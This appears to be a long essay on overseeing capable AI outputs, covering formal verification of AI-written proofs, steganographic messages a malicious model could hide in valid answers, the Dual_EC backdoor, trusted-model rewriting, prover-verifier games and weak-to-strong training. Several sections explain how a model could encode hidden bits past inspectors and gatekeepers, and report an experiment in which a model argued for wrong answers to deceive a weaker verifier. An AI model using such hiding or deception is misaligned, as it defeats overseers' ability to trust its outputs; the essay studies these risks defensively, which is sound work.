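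A verified checker deals with both concerns because it comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement, provided set theory is sound. Breitner first tried a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow. Proving once that the whole program is sound avoids most of that work during a check, and on the Riemann proof con-leche took about an eighth as long as nanoda. An overseer still has to trust the computer that runs con-leche and the software that checked its soundness proof, but that is much less risky than trusting the author of 17 million lines.

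Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so Claude was reporting on its own proof. Someone who suspects Claude of malice doesn't have to rely on those reports. Sutherland published the exported proof, with codes that reveal any change to the file, and anyone with a large enough computer can run con-leche on it without using an AI.

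### When the code proves something else

Buzzard's question about the statement was unusually easy to answer for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had already written and vetted the statement. A large release by OpenAI shows how much can go wrong when nobody has done that.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers that its models had written. Benjamin Friedman reports in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the models worked on each result for about three hours on average. Around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Buzzard reports that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with such code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but an overseer who treated every paper with Lean code as fully checked would have been wrong about roughly one in eight of them.

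One of the papers has a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers this result impressive, but it is not the full conjecture.

OpenAI has retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. As of 20 November, Aaronson knew of no AI result with a Lean certificate that had needed a retraction, though several without one had. The OpenAI papers alone are weak evidence for Lean's value, because three retractions among about 400 papers without Lean code is a rate below 1%, and at that rate one would expect only two or three among the papers with Lean code. The better reason to trust Lean here is that a sign error makes a step in a formal proof invalid, so Lean's kernel would reject it.

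Some statements are hard to check because they depend on so many definitions. One proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture uses over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The meaning of the theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the difficult definitions.

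He thinks the strongest evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that its system proved it. A mistake in the definition of one group would probably have made the classification false, so no valid proof would exist. This argument is useful, but only for mistakes that make a theorem false. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove, such as an extra assumption, would leave it provable.

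*FaithSieve* (2026), which proposes a way to grade proofs with Lean's help, lists several mistakes an AI can make when translating a claim into Lean. The AI may add conditions, reverse an implication, weaken the conclusion or swap the claim for another that it can prove. Lean's kernel will accept a valid proof of any of these, so checking the proof with more kernels won't catch the mistake. Somebody has to compare the Lean statement with the intended claim.

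### A correct theorem with an unchecked paper

Even when the statement is right, the Lean proof may not follow the proof in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. The theorem is that the polynomial

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

is never negative when x ≥ −1. This is true, because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave ChatGPT a proof with the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0 although p(0) = 1. They asked it to write this argument in Lean. ChatGPT corrected the factors and returned a valid proof. Lean had confirmed the theorem, but the argument that the user supplied was still wrong.

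Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in a much more important case. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in a finite time. The paper came with Lean code. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The corresponding results in the code are weaker because they require m + 5 derivatives of that second function. Another bound has a different form and a different proof in the code.

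The weaker lemma was evidently enough, since the code still reaches its final theorem. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the certificate does not guarantee that the paper is correct, though they do not dispute the theorem or claim that the paper's argument is wrong. A mathematician who used the paper's stronger bound elsewhere would be relying on something that Lean had never checked.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of predicting whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. No program can solve even the halting problem in every case, so a perfect automatic translator is impossible. But people can still compare one paper with its code. When they asked ChatGPT to look for differences in the Navier–Stokes lemma, it found the extra derivative in under four minutes.

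An overseer should treat the theorem and the paper as separate outputs. If the Lean statement correctly expresses the theorem and the checkers accept the proof, the overseer can release the theorem as proved. The paper's explanation and intermediate results may still be answers that only one model can produce, which need a separate check.

### Knowing that a theorem is true without knowing why

Alpöge published no paper, which avoided a mismatch between paper and code but left mathematicians with very little explanation of the theorem. Rubinstein began writing a guide to the proof with help from Claude and two other AI systems. By 22 November the guide had reached 265 pages, but its version of the argument still depended on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove. The Lean proof contains no such gaps, so the theorem does not depend on the guide.

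Many uses of a theorem require only that it is true. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now rely on those results without understanding Alpöge's argument. For example, volunteers working in Lean almost immediately combined his proof with an existing formal one to establish Robin's inequality, a statement about the divisors of whole numbers.

Understanding matters more to someone who wants to solve a different problem. Fortnow thinks people mostly read proofs to learn techniques, but adds that a mathematician could now ask ChatGPT to adapt an old proof to a new conjecture. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) says he would welcome an AI's answer to a question that had bothered him for years, but would not consider the work finished until he understood why the answer was true.

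Friedman goes further. He believes results that Lean has verified, but he considers this an appeal to authority, and says he does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. That standard makes sense for a mathematician's own learning. If it governed the release of AI outputs, however, the Riemann proof would be withheld for years, and human skill would limit what could be released, just as the weaker models' skill does under an agreement rule. Human readers also miss errors that Lean's kernel would catch.

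People may need AI to understand such proofs. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard even to solve approximately. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Shtetl-Optimized* that Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked Astra, an OpenAI model, to piece together the properties of one construction from claims scattered throughout the paper. The Lean certificate matters more when readers need a model to explain the proof, because it doesn't depend on the model's explanation being honest or correct.

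None of these checks rules out information hidden in a valid proof, and 17 million lines leave plenty of room for it.

### Waiting for a second model

Sometimes an answer that only one model has produced does not remain unique for long. On 23 November 2026, three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic published Claude's proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about the limits of addition and multiplication.

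The conjecture compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, both are sums of many products, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for a 20 × 20 grid. The only difference is that some terms in the determinant have minus signs. These signs make a shortcut possible, so a computer can find a large determinant quickly. The conjecture is that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any polynomial in n, the width of the grid.

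OpenAI published its own proof 3 hours and 47 minutes after Anthropic's, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Anthropic's came with 73,000 lines of Lean and OpenAI's with 440,000. Requiring proofs from two companies would have delayed an overseer by less than four hours.

However, the two companies did not prove exactly the same thing. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the minimum number of operations in each result:

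$$\text{Anthropic: } 2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})} \qquad\qquad \text{OpenAI: } 2^{\Omega((\log n)^{5/4})}.$$

The symbol Ω means "at least some constant times". A polynomial such as n¹⁰ equals 2 to the power 10 log n (in base 2), and both exponents above eventually outgrow any fixed multiple of log n. Both results therefore imply VP ≠ VNP, but OpenAI's proof does not confirm Anthropic's stronger bound. An agreement rule would have released "VP ≠ VNP" after four hours but still withheld the stronger bound, which only Anthropic's proof and its Lean code supported.

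The proofs may also be less independent than their separate origins suggest. Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, says the proofs share some ideas but differ at several key steps. The Lean checks are therefore a better safeguard against a shared mistake than the fact that both companies reached the same result.

The four-hour gap may also understate how long an overseer would have to wait. It is the time between two publications, and OpenAI may have published when it did because Anthropic just had. If Anthropic had kept its proof secret until another company found one, OpenAI might have taken longer to release its own. A later proof is also not always a second discovery. The shorter Riemann proof appeared within five days, but Sernau and Claude wrote it by reworking the first.

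Waiting for a second proof makes most sense when delay does little harm and several developers are close to the same result. The overseer cannot know in advance whether that proof will take hours or years, but the time a checker needs is usually more predictable. In September 2026 Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician working with Alpöge on fluid equations, published three results that Lean had verified. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that he held back a fourth because its Lean verification had not finished.

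## Answers that are correct and still unsafe

A checker tests only the properties that someone gave it to test. Suppose a company asks a model for a program that sorts its customer list by name. The program always sorts the names correctly, so it passes every test, but once a month it also copies the list to a server abroad.

A formal proof that a sorting program meets its specification would not help if the specification says only that the output must be a sorted version of the input. The overseer could add that the program must not use the network, and enforce this by running it on a machine with no connection. But the program might still leak the list through something else outsiders can observe, such as its running time. Each new rule stops one kind of harm, which someone has to think of first.

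### What inspection cannot find

Kalai and colleagues argue against relying on inspection partly by citing Fred Cohen's 1987 result that no detector can correctly classify every possible program as a virus or not. If a perfect detector existed, an attacker could write a program that runs the detector on its own code and spreads only if the detector calls it harmless. Either verdict would then be wrong.

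This result applies to a detector that must be right about all programs, so it doesn't imply that any particular back door is hard to find. An overseer can avoid the problem by rejecting every program it cannot prove harmless, but it would then reject many harmless programs, probably including some valuable lone answers.

Hidden messages are a harder problem. A model writing text often reaches a point where two words, such as "big" and "large", are equally likely, and it picks one at random. A malicious model could use this choice to send one bit of a secret message. It takes the next bit of the message, flips it if the next bit of a secret key is 1, and picks "big" for 0 and "large" for 1. Because the key is random, each word still comes up half the time. The text has exactly the same distribution as honest text, so no inspector without the key could tell them apart, however intelligent.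 An accomplice with the key can read the message.

In practice the two sides would share a short key and stretch it with a cryptographic function. The guarantee then holds only if the inspector cannot break that function. It also requires that the model have several acceptable answers to choose from, so it does not apply to a question with only one.

Kalai and colleagues tried a method of this kind on Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images. They hid made-up 20-digit credit card numbers in 150 pictures of ordinary scenes, such as a lighthouse in a storm. The pictures looked normal, but a decoder recovered the full 67-bit number from every one.

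They then ran consensus sampling on two honest sources and one that hid numbers in its pictures. Across 30 prompts, the method released none of the pictures with hidden numbers, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. This was an easy case because both honest sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely.

Rewording a text destroys many hidden messages, but some encoding methods survive it. Kalai and colleagues cite work showing that a model can hide a message in the meaning of a text, so that it can't be removed without changing what the text says. For example, if the message depends on whether the car in a story is red or blue, a faithful paraphrase will preserve it.

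### A back door in an approved standard

The random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG shows how a product can pass official tests and still be unsafe. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces its history and explains the mathematics.

Encryption software needs random numbers that outsiders cannot predict. Dual_EC produces them from two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Multiplying a point by a whole number s is easy, but nobody has published a practical way to recover s from the result. At each step the generator has a secret state s. It outputs most of the x-coordinate of sQ, and the x-coordinate of sP becomes its next state:

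$$r = x(sQ), \qquad s_{\text{next}} = x(sP).$$

Now suppose an attacker knows a number d for which P = dQ. The generator leaves out 16 bits of r, so the attacker tries all 65,536 possibilities for them and recovers the point sQ. Multiplying it by d gives

$$d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,$$

and the x-coordinate of sP is the next state. The attacker can now predict every later number, including those that the software uses as secret keys.

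Whoever chose P and Q could easily have arranged to know d, and nobody else can tell from the points whether they did. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a cryptographer at NIST, asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. Anyone with that private key can work out d. Johnson added that the designers could have generated Q in a standard way, but that the NSA had rejected this and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

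NIST approved the generator in June 2006. In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed publicly how a back door could work. NIST kept the standard, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers. In September 2013 newspapers reported on NSA memos that appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST (2014) removed the generator from its draft guidance the following April, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence.

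NIST's validation programme made the problem worse. The standard explained how users could generate their own points, but only products that used the official points could pass validation. Implementing the official version correctly meant including the back door.

Bernstein and colleagues worked with other researchers to test how serious this was. They replaced the points in four widely used software libraries with points for which they knew d. With a small computing cluster, they could break a connection secured by one of the libraries in under three seconds. Most of the other attacks took between one and three hours.

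Dual_EC, a random number generator approved by NIST, is good evidence that a design can pass validation with a hidden weakness, but it was not a brilliant answer that nobody else could match. Kalai and colleagues use it as a warning against trusting a lone genius, and say that it appeared to be "the most elegant and well-designed option at the time". The history that Bernstein and colleagues give doesn't support this. Dual_EC was thousands of times slower than the alternatives, and cryptographers had shown before NIST approved it that its numbers were slightly biased, so an overseer could have rejected it on quality alone. Public inspection also uncovered the possible back door, although it could not establish whether anyone had the key.

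A later attack shows how little an intruder may need to change. In December 2015 Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in the operating system of some of its network devices. Juniper had used Dual_EC with its own Q. According to *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, an independent analysis, the change that made the encryption breakable only replaced a few constants, including Q. The devices still worked, but an attacker who knew the d for the new Q could decrypt their traffic. Specifying Q takes about 257 bits, less than a short sentence of text.

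### Counting the room for hidden content

The number of acceptable outputs limits how much information a model can hide in its answer. If a model can choose among N equally valid answers, its choice can convey at most log₂ N bits. With 1,024 valid answers, the limit is 10 bits. The table applies the same calculation to simplified examples.

| What the overseer releases | Choices open to the model | Most it can hide |
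|---|---|---|
| "The theorem is proved", or nothing | 2 | 1 bit |
| A proof in a fixed form, with 16 possible arguments | 16 | 4 bits |
| A proof with 20 lemmas that can go in any order | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 61 bits |
| A program with 10,000 lines and one two-way choice on each | 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 10,000 bits |

Releasing only the verdict is the safest option. If a sound checker has accepted the proof, a malicious model cannot make the verdict false and can only decide whether to supply a proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, an overseer could have announced the result and kept the 17 million lines of Lean private. With one two-way choice per line, those lines could have hidden about two megabytes of data.

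If people need the proof itself, software can put it into a standard form by deleting comments, renaming variables according to a set rule and sorting the lemmas. This removes the 61 bits in the table, but it cannot remove the model's choice between different arguments.

The 10,000 bits in the program are enough for 39 256-bit encryption keys. But the number of bits hidden in a program is a poor guide to the damage it could do. Unlike a secret message, which does nothing until an accomplice reads it, a program acts when it runs. Reversing one comparison in a login check takes a single bit and could let anyone in.

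An overseer could try to remove the model's freedom to choose between proofs by asking for the shortest valid one, or the alphabetically first if several are equally short. Only one proof meets that description, but it is hard to check that a proof is the shortest. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, an online essay, imagines a hostile genie, far cleverer than all human scientists, that can communicate only through a filter its owner controls. The filter could reject invalid proofs. But if the genie sent the fifth-shortest proof, the filter usually couldn't detect that four shorter ones existed, so the genie could still use its choice of proof to send a message.

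Similarly, cryptographers often take constants from a familiar number, such as the first digits of π, to show that they had no chance to pick values with a secret weakness. Digits from some point millions of places into π would be less convincing, because the designer could have tried many starting points. A public procedure for choosing Q would have made it much harder for the designers of Dual_EC to know d.

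### Short hints to a trusted model

In an appendix titled "Designing for overlap", Kalai and colleagues suggest ways to use strong models' knowledge without releasing text those models generated. The suggestions rely on a small, weak model that the overseer trusts not to insert hidden harm. Kalai and colleagues want more overlap between the models' outputs so that consensus sampling abstains less often, but an overseer could also use these methods without an agreement rule.

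In the simplest version, a strong model writes a short hint for the problem, and the trusted model reads the problem and the hint and writes the answer. The strong model can no longer choose the answer's wording or add a few lines of its own, but it can still choose a hint that makes the trusted model more likely to do something harmful.

The length of the hint limits this danger. A hint of h bits can take 2^h different values. Let e_c be the probability that the trusted model produces something harmful after hint c, and let e be the average of these probabilities over all possible hints. The probabilities then add up to 2^h × e, and none of them can be larger than the total:

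$$\max_c e_c \;\le\; \sum_c e_c \;=\; 2^h e.$$

If the trusted model's average risk with a random 10-bit hint is one in a billion, its risk with the worst hint is at most 1,024 in a billion, or about one in a million, however clever the strong model is. If even one of the 1,024 hints reliably caused harm, the average risk would be about one in a thousand.

The weak point is the value of e. To show by testing that a risk is below one in a billion, an overseer would need about three billion harmless runs and a way to recognise the harm. The estimate of e therefore has to rest on other reasons for trusting the small model, such as how its developers trained it or how little it can do.

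Ten bits is also very little. The overseer could write a list of 1,024 proof techniques and let the strong model pick one. With 30 bits, enough to pick two words from a list of about 33,000, the bound in this example is above 100%.

The same arithmetic limits how much a hint can help. If the trusted model finds a correct proof one time in a million with a random 10-bit hint, the best 10-bit hint raises its chance to at most about one in a thousand. A hint that makes success certain would need at least 20 bits, and the bound on harm would then be about one in a thousand.

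A short hint works best when the only difficulty is finding one idea. In the puzzle of the chessboard with two missing corners, "look at the colours of the squares" may be enough. But suppose a proof requires 200 separate decisions, and the trusted model has an even chance of getting each one wrong. Without a hint, it would find the proof one time in 2²⁰⁰, so a hint that made success certain would need at least 200 bits. Many hard proofs are probably more like this, with long technical steps that do not follow from the main idea.

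*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tests much longer hints by giving weaker models progressively longer opening sections of stronger models' reasoning and measuring how often the weaker models then answer correctly. The 84,396 pieces of reasoning came from 12 models answering mathematics, science and law-school admission questions. Leading open models did relatively poorly on measures of how efficient their reasoning was or how well it transferred to weaker models. A model that is good at solving problems may therefore need extra training to give good hints.

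Kalai and colleagues suggest collecting hints from several large models. But if only one of them can find the proof, only one hint will be useful, and consensus sampling on the resulting answers would again give the proof a low probability. To keep the discovery, the overseer would have to give that one hint to every copy of the small trusted model, and rely on the hint bound and its trust in that model for protection.

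### Strong models as gatekeepers

Strong models can also judge answers that the trusted model writes. They accept or reject each answer, and the overseer releases the first one they accept, so every released word comes from the trusted model.

A malicious gatekeeper can still influence the result by rejecting candidates until one suits its purpose. If the trusted model writes up to 1,000 candidates and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of being harmful, the overseer releases something harmful at most one time in a million, which is about the same limit as for a 10-bit hint. The gatekeeper could also wait for a candidate that encodes a particular 10-bit message, which would take about 1,000 candidates on average. Requiring several gatekeepers to agree doesn't fully prevent this, because any one of them can keep rejecting candidates.

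Gatekeepers are useful when the trusted model sometimes gets the answer right but cannot recognise it. If the trusted model would need a million attempts to write one correct proof, the risk bound becomes a million times larger. If it would need 2²⁰⁰ attempts, the method will never release the proof.

### Drawing from the valid answers

Another suggestion is to define the ideal output as a random draw from the trusted model's valid answers. For a theorem, the set of valid answers V could be every proof that a proof checker accepts. If p(y) is the probability that the trusted model writes y, the new probability of a valid proof is

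$$p(y \mid V) = \frac{p(y)}{p(V)},$$

where p(V) is the total probability of all valid proofs. A proof chosen in this way contains the reasoning needed to be valid, while its style and its remaining choices are those of the trusted model.

One way to draw from this distribution is to have the trusted model write proofs until the checker accepts one. This needs no strong model, but it takes 1/p(V) attempts on average. It can also make harmful output more likely. If the trusted model writes harmful text with probability e, the probability that an accepted proof is harmful can be as high as e/p(V). For example, if one attempt in a million is a valid proof and one in a billion is harmful, up to one in a thousand accepted proofs could be harmful. The true risk could be far lower, since harmful proofs may be no more likely to pass the checker than harmless ones.

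A strong model could learn to produce such random draws of proofs much faster, but the overseer would then have to know that the model was drawing at random and not selecting proofs that carried a message. If several strong models had learned the same distribution, consensus sampling could keep a malicious one from departing far from it. This method could reduce abstentions caused by differences in style, but it doesn't solve the problem when only one model can find a valid proof, because there is no second model to compare it with.

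### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train a strong model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school mathematics problems. They first found that training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions hard to follow. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at judging them.

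Their alternative was a game with several rounds. In each round, they trained a small verifier to predict whether a solution was correct, then trained a larger model, the prover, to convince it. The prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The next verifier trained on both kinds of solution, so it learned to detect the kinds of errors that had fooled earlier verifiers.

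Over the rounds, the contractors became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. Training worked even when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover also gave poor results, possibly because the prover could predict the verifier's mistakes too easily.

The clearer solutions were correct less often. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy of Kirchner and colleagues' prover at 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only for correctness. To avoid this loss, they had one model, the solver, find the answer and another, the translator, rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check. In their tests, the solver was right on 57.0% of problems and the translator on 56.9%, while a prover trained in the ordinary way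 was right on 22.3%.

Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the new solutions easier to check. They also note that their ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which could explain part of its poor score. The translator started from the same model as the solver, so it was not a small model that an overseer had special reason to trust.

A weak verifier can also question a strong model directly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) tested this by giving Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 the correct answers to difficult science questions and telling it to argue for wrong ones. The smaller Haiku 4.5 could question it for up to 12 rounds, and accepted the wrong answer in 6.1% of 198 runs. When Sonnet also knew that the verifier was a smaller model and was told to keep up a convincing defence, the rate was 9.1%. These rates apply only to two simple strategies,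 and a model trained to deceive might succeed more often.

All three experiments measured whether the verifier or the reader could recognise a wrong answer, and none tested for hidden content. In Kirchner and colleagues' game, the helpful prover would earn a full reward for a correct, clear solution even if its wording carried a secret message. Kim and Lee noticed that their translator's solutions became shorter and more structured, which might leave less room for such messages, but they did not measure this.

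### What survives a rewrite

Having a trusted model rebuild an answer removes most of what a malicious model could hide in its wording, but not harm that is part of the idea. If a trusted programmer had written Dual_EC from scratch by following the standard, the back door would still have worked, because it depended on the official Q.

A 10-bit hint could have been enough to suggest building the generator from elliptic curves, but it would have been too short to specify Q, a 257-bit point. The programmer would have had to choose Q independently, and could have done so in a way that left nobody knowing d. Rebuilding therefore protects against a malicious lone model when the trusted model receives only a very short hint, or when the overseer can independently check or replace everything the trusted model copies from a longer hint.

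Many valuable lone answers will not fit these conditions. This may not matter much for a theorem, because an overseer can release the checked verdict and keep the proof private. If mathematicians want an explanation, a trusted model could write one after reading the whole proof, but the hint bound would then be useless.

A long program is more difficult, because users need the program itself. If a trusted model reads the strong model's version and rewrites it, a malicious strong model has to get its back door past the trusted model and into the new code. Rewriting makes an attack harder and is probably worth doing for software that will handle sensitive data. But the hint bound gives no guarantee for input that long, and the trusted model, being weaker, may copy a flaw it doesn't understand.

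## Training a strong model under weaker supervision

Training a strong model under a weaker supervisor can do more lasting damage than an agreement rule. The rule discards a correct answer that only one model gives, but training can teach the model to stop giving such answers.

Suppose a supervisor who is right on 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions rewards a model each time their answers match. A model that answers every question correctly earns 60 rewards, while one that copies the supervisor earns 100. The training therefore penalises correct answers on the 40 questions the supervisor gets wrong.

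Weak-to-strong training means training a stronger model, the student, on labels or judgments from a weaker supervisor. In practice, the student often ends up better than the supervisor, contrary to what the example suggests.

### The original experiment

People cannot yet practise supervising AI that is far more capable than they are. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, therefore put a small language model in the human's place. Their experiment at OpenAI had three steps:

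1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new questions. These are the weak labels.
2. Train a large model on the weak labels alone.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done. This is the ceiling.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

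If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. On chess puzzles, the share of the gap recovered was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size.

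The results were worst on a third task, predicting which of two chatbot responses people prefer, where students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. This task was the closest to how developers align real systems, because they train chatbots using reward models that learn to predict these preferences. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback will probably work poorly for superhuman models without further advances.

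A student can beat its supervisor because it has already learned a great deal from reading text. The weak labels only have to show it which question to answer, not teach it science or grammar. OpenAI's 2023 announcement of this work, *Weak-to-strong generalization*, reports that students answered correctly even on hard problems where their small supervisor had failed. Larger students also copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did.

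Training the student too much on weak labels can undo its gain over the supervisor. On the preference task, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the weak labels perfectly would do no better than its supervisor, giving a PGR of zero. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a simple mathematical model, where a student with no more capacity than its teacher can outperform it, but only with an intermediate number of teacher-labelled examples.

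The language results may be too optimistic for two reasons. The large models' original training data probably included similar questions and answers, which would make that knowledge easier to bring out than a discovery no human has written down. The models also had little training in imitating small language models, whereas a future model trained on human writing may be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say, including the supervisor's mistakes.

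### Letting the student disagree

Burns and colleagues' most successful remedy on language tasks was the confidence loss, which trains the student partly on its own opinion. On a yes-or-no question, let w be the supervisor's probability that the answer is yes, and let s be 1 if the student leans towards yes and 0 if it leans towards no. The student trains towards the target

$$(1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha\,s,$$

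where α is often 0.5. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.9. Ordinary training would pull the student towards 0.3, and so towards changing its answer. With the confidence loss the target is 0.65, so the student becomes less sure but still says yes.

This raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but it slightly reduced performance when the student was small. The formula preserves the student's mistakes as well as its correct answers, since the target in the example is 0.65 whether the true answer is yes or no.

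Other remedies helped on other tasks, but no method worked well on every task. For chess, a small model supervised a slightly larger one, which supervised the next, and so on up to the largest. For the preference task, letting the student first read the conversations without ratings raised the PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points.

### How disagreement can measure improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that a student's disagreement with its supervisor can measure how much it has improved. Their theorem covers tasks where the answer is a number, such as how well a molecule dissolves. The error of a model is its average squared distance from the truth, and the misfit is the average squared distance between the student's answers and the supervisor's. Then

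$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit}.$$

If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18. The theorem requires four things:

- Errors count by their square.
- The functions the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two is also in the set. This holds if training adjusts only a network's last linear layer.
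- One of those functions gives the true answers.
- The student finds the function that fits the weak labels best over all possible questions, not only over a sample.

The proof uses a version of Pythagoras' theorem. The student ends up at the point in its set of functions closest to the supervisor. Because the set is convex and contains the truth, the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at a right angle or a wider one. The squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is therefore at least the sum of the other two squared distances. The student fails to copy only what none of its functions can produce, and since the truth is one of those functions, whatever it fails to copy must be error.

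This doesn't guarantee that the student is right in any single disagreement. Suppose the student can only give the same number for every question, and the true answer is always 10. The supervisor says 10 on half of the questions and 14 on the other half, so its error is (0 + 16)/2 = 8. The student settles on 12. Its misfit is 4 and its error is 4, exactly as the theorem allows. But on the half of the questions where the supervisor was right, the student's disagreement made the answer worse.

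Now suppose that the true answers are 10 on half of the questions and 14 on the other half. The supervisor is perfect, the student still settles on 12, and the misfit is still 4, but it now measures how much worse the student is than the supervisor. The theorem no longer applies because the student cannot represent the true answers. Charikar and colleagues saw the same reversal in experiments when they made the better model the supervisor.

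The labels and the student's answers are identical in the two cases, so nobody could tell the cases apart without knowing some true answers. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove that this problem is general for students of a similar mathematical kind. They construct a pair of cases with the same unlabelled data, where training on a given supervisor helps in one case and hurts in the other. Any method that uses no true answers will misjudge at least one of them half the time or more. A small set of correct labels can show whether the training helps, and the number needed to choose between supervisors does not grow with the size of the student.

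The misfit is still useful where its conditions roughly hold. Charikar and colleagues trained eight students, each under a different supervisor, to predict a property of molecules, then picked the student with the lowest supervisor's error minus misfit. That student was the most accurate of the eight, but its error was 1.07, while the formula predicted 0.90. The formula therefore ranked the students better than it predicted their errors. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, with a different measure of distance.

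### Choosing which labels to use

A developer can leave out weak labels that do harm. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) train the student to estimate the probability that it already knows the answer to a question. When this probability is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer instead of the supervisor's. For the remaining questions, the method shifts each weak label slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

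The student in their experiments was Qwen-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters. The table shows the PGR on three sets of yes-or-no questions.

| Supervisor | Questions | Weak labels only | Confidence loss | Selective training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Science (SciQ) | 46.0% | 61.0% | 64.8% |
| | Reading (BoolQ) | 3.9% | −10.8% | 14.9% |
| | Common sense (CosmosQA) | 21.4% | 27.5% | 35.2% |
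| Qwen-1.8B | Science (SciQ) | 44.8% | 59.4% | 70.8% |
| | Reading (BoolQ) | 17.6% | 32.9% | 40.7% |
| | Common sense (CosmosQA) | 21.2% | 20.9% | 44.6% |

Selective training did best in every row, but most of the gap remained in four of the six. In one row, the confidence loss left the student worse than its supervisor.

The method also used correct answers, which the other methods did not have. The student needs them to learn to predict which questions it will answer correctly, and Lang and colleagues took them from a separate science test. They then checked how well these predictions carried over to other subjects by measuring how often the student gave a higher score to a question it would get right than to one it would get wrong. Guessing would score 50%. The student scored 89% on SciQ but only 48% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It could not tell which of those problems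 it could solve, so it would be a poor judge of when to overrule its supervisor on them.

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) evaluates the supervisor's labels instead. A small network uses the supervisor's internal activity to predict whether each label is correct, and the student trains only on the labels with the highest scores. The network learns from one test with known answers and also works on other tests in the same format, but it works less well when the format changes, for example from multiple choice to chess.

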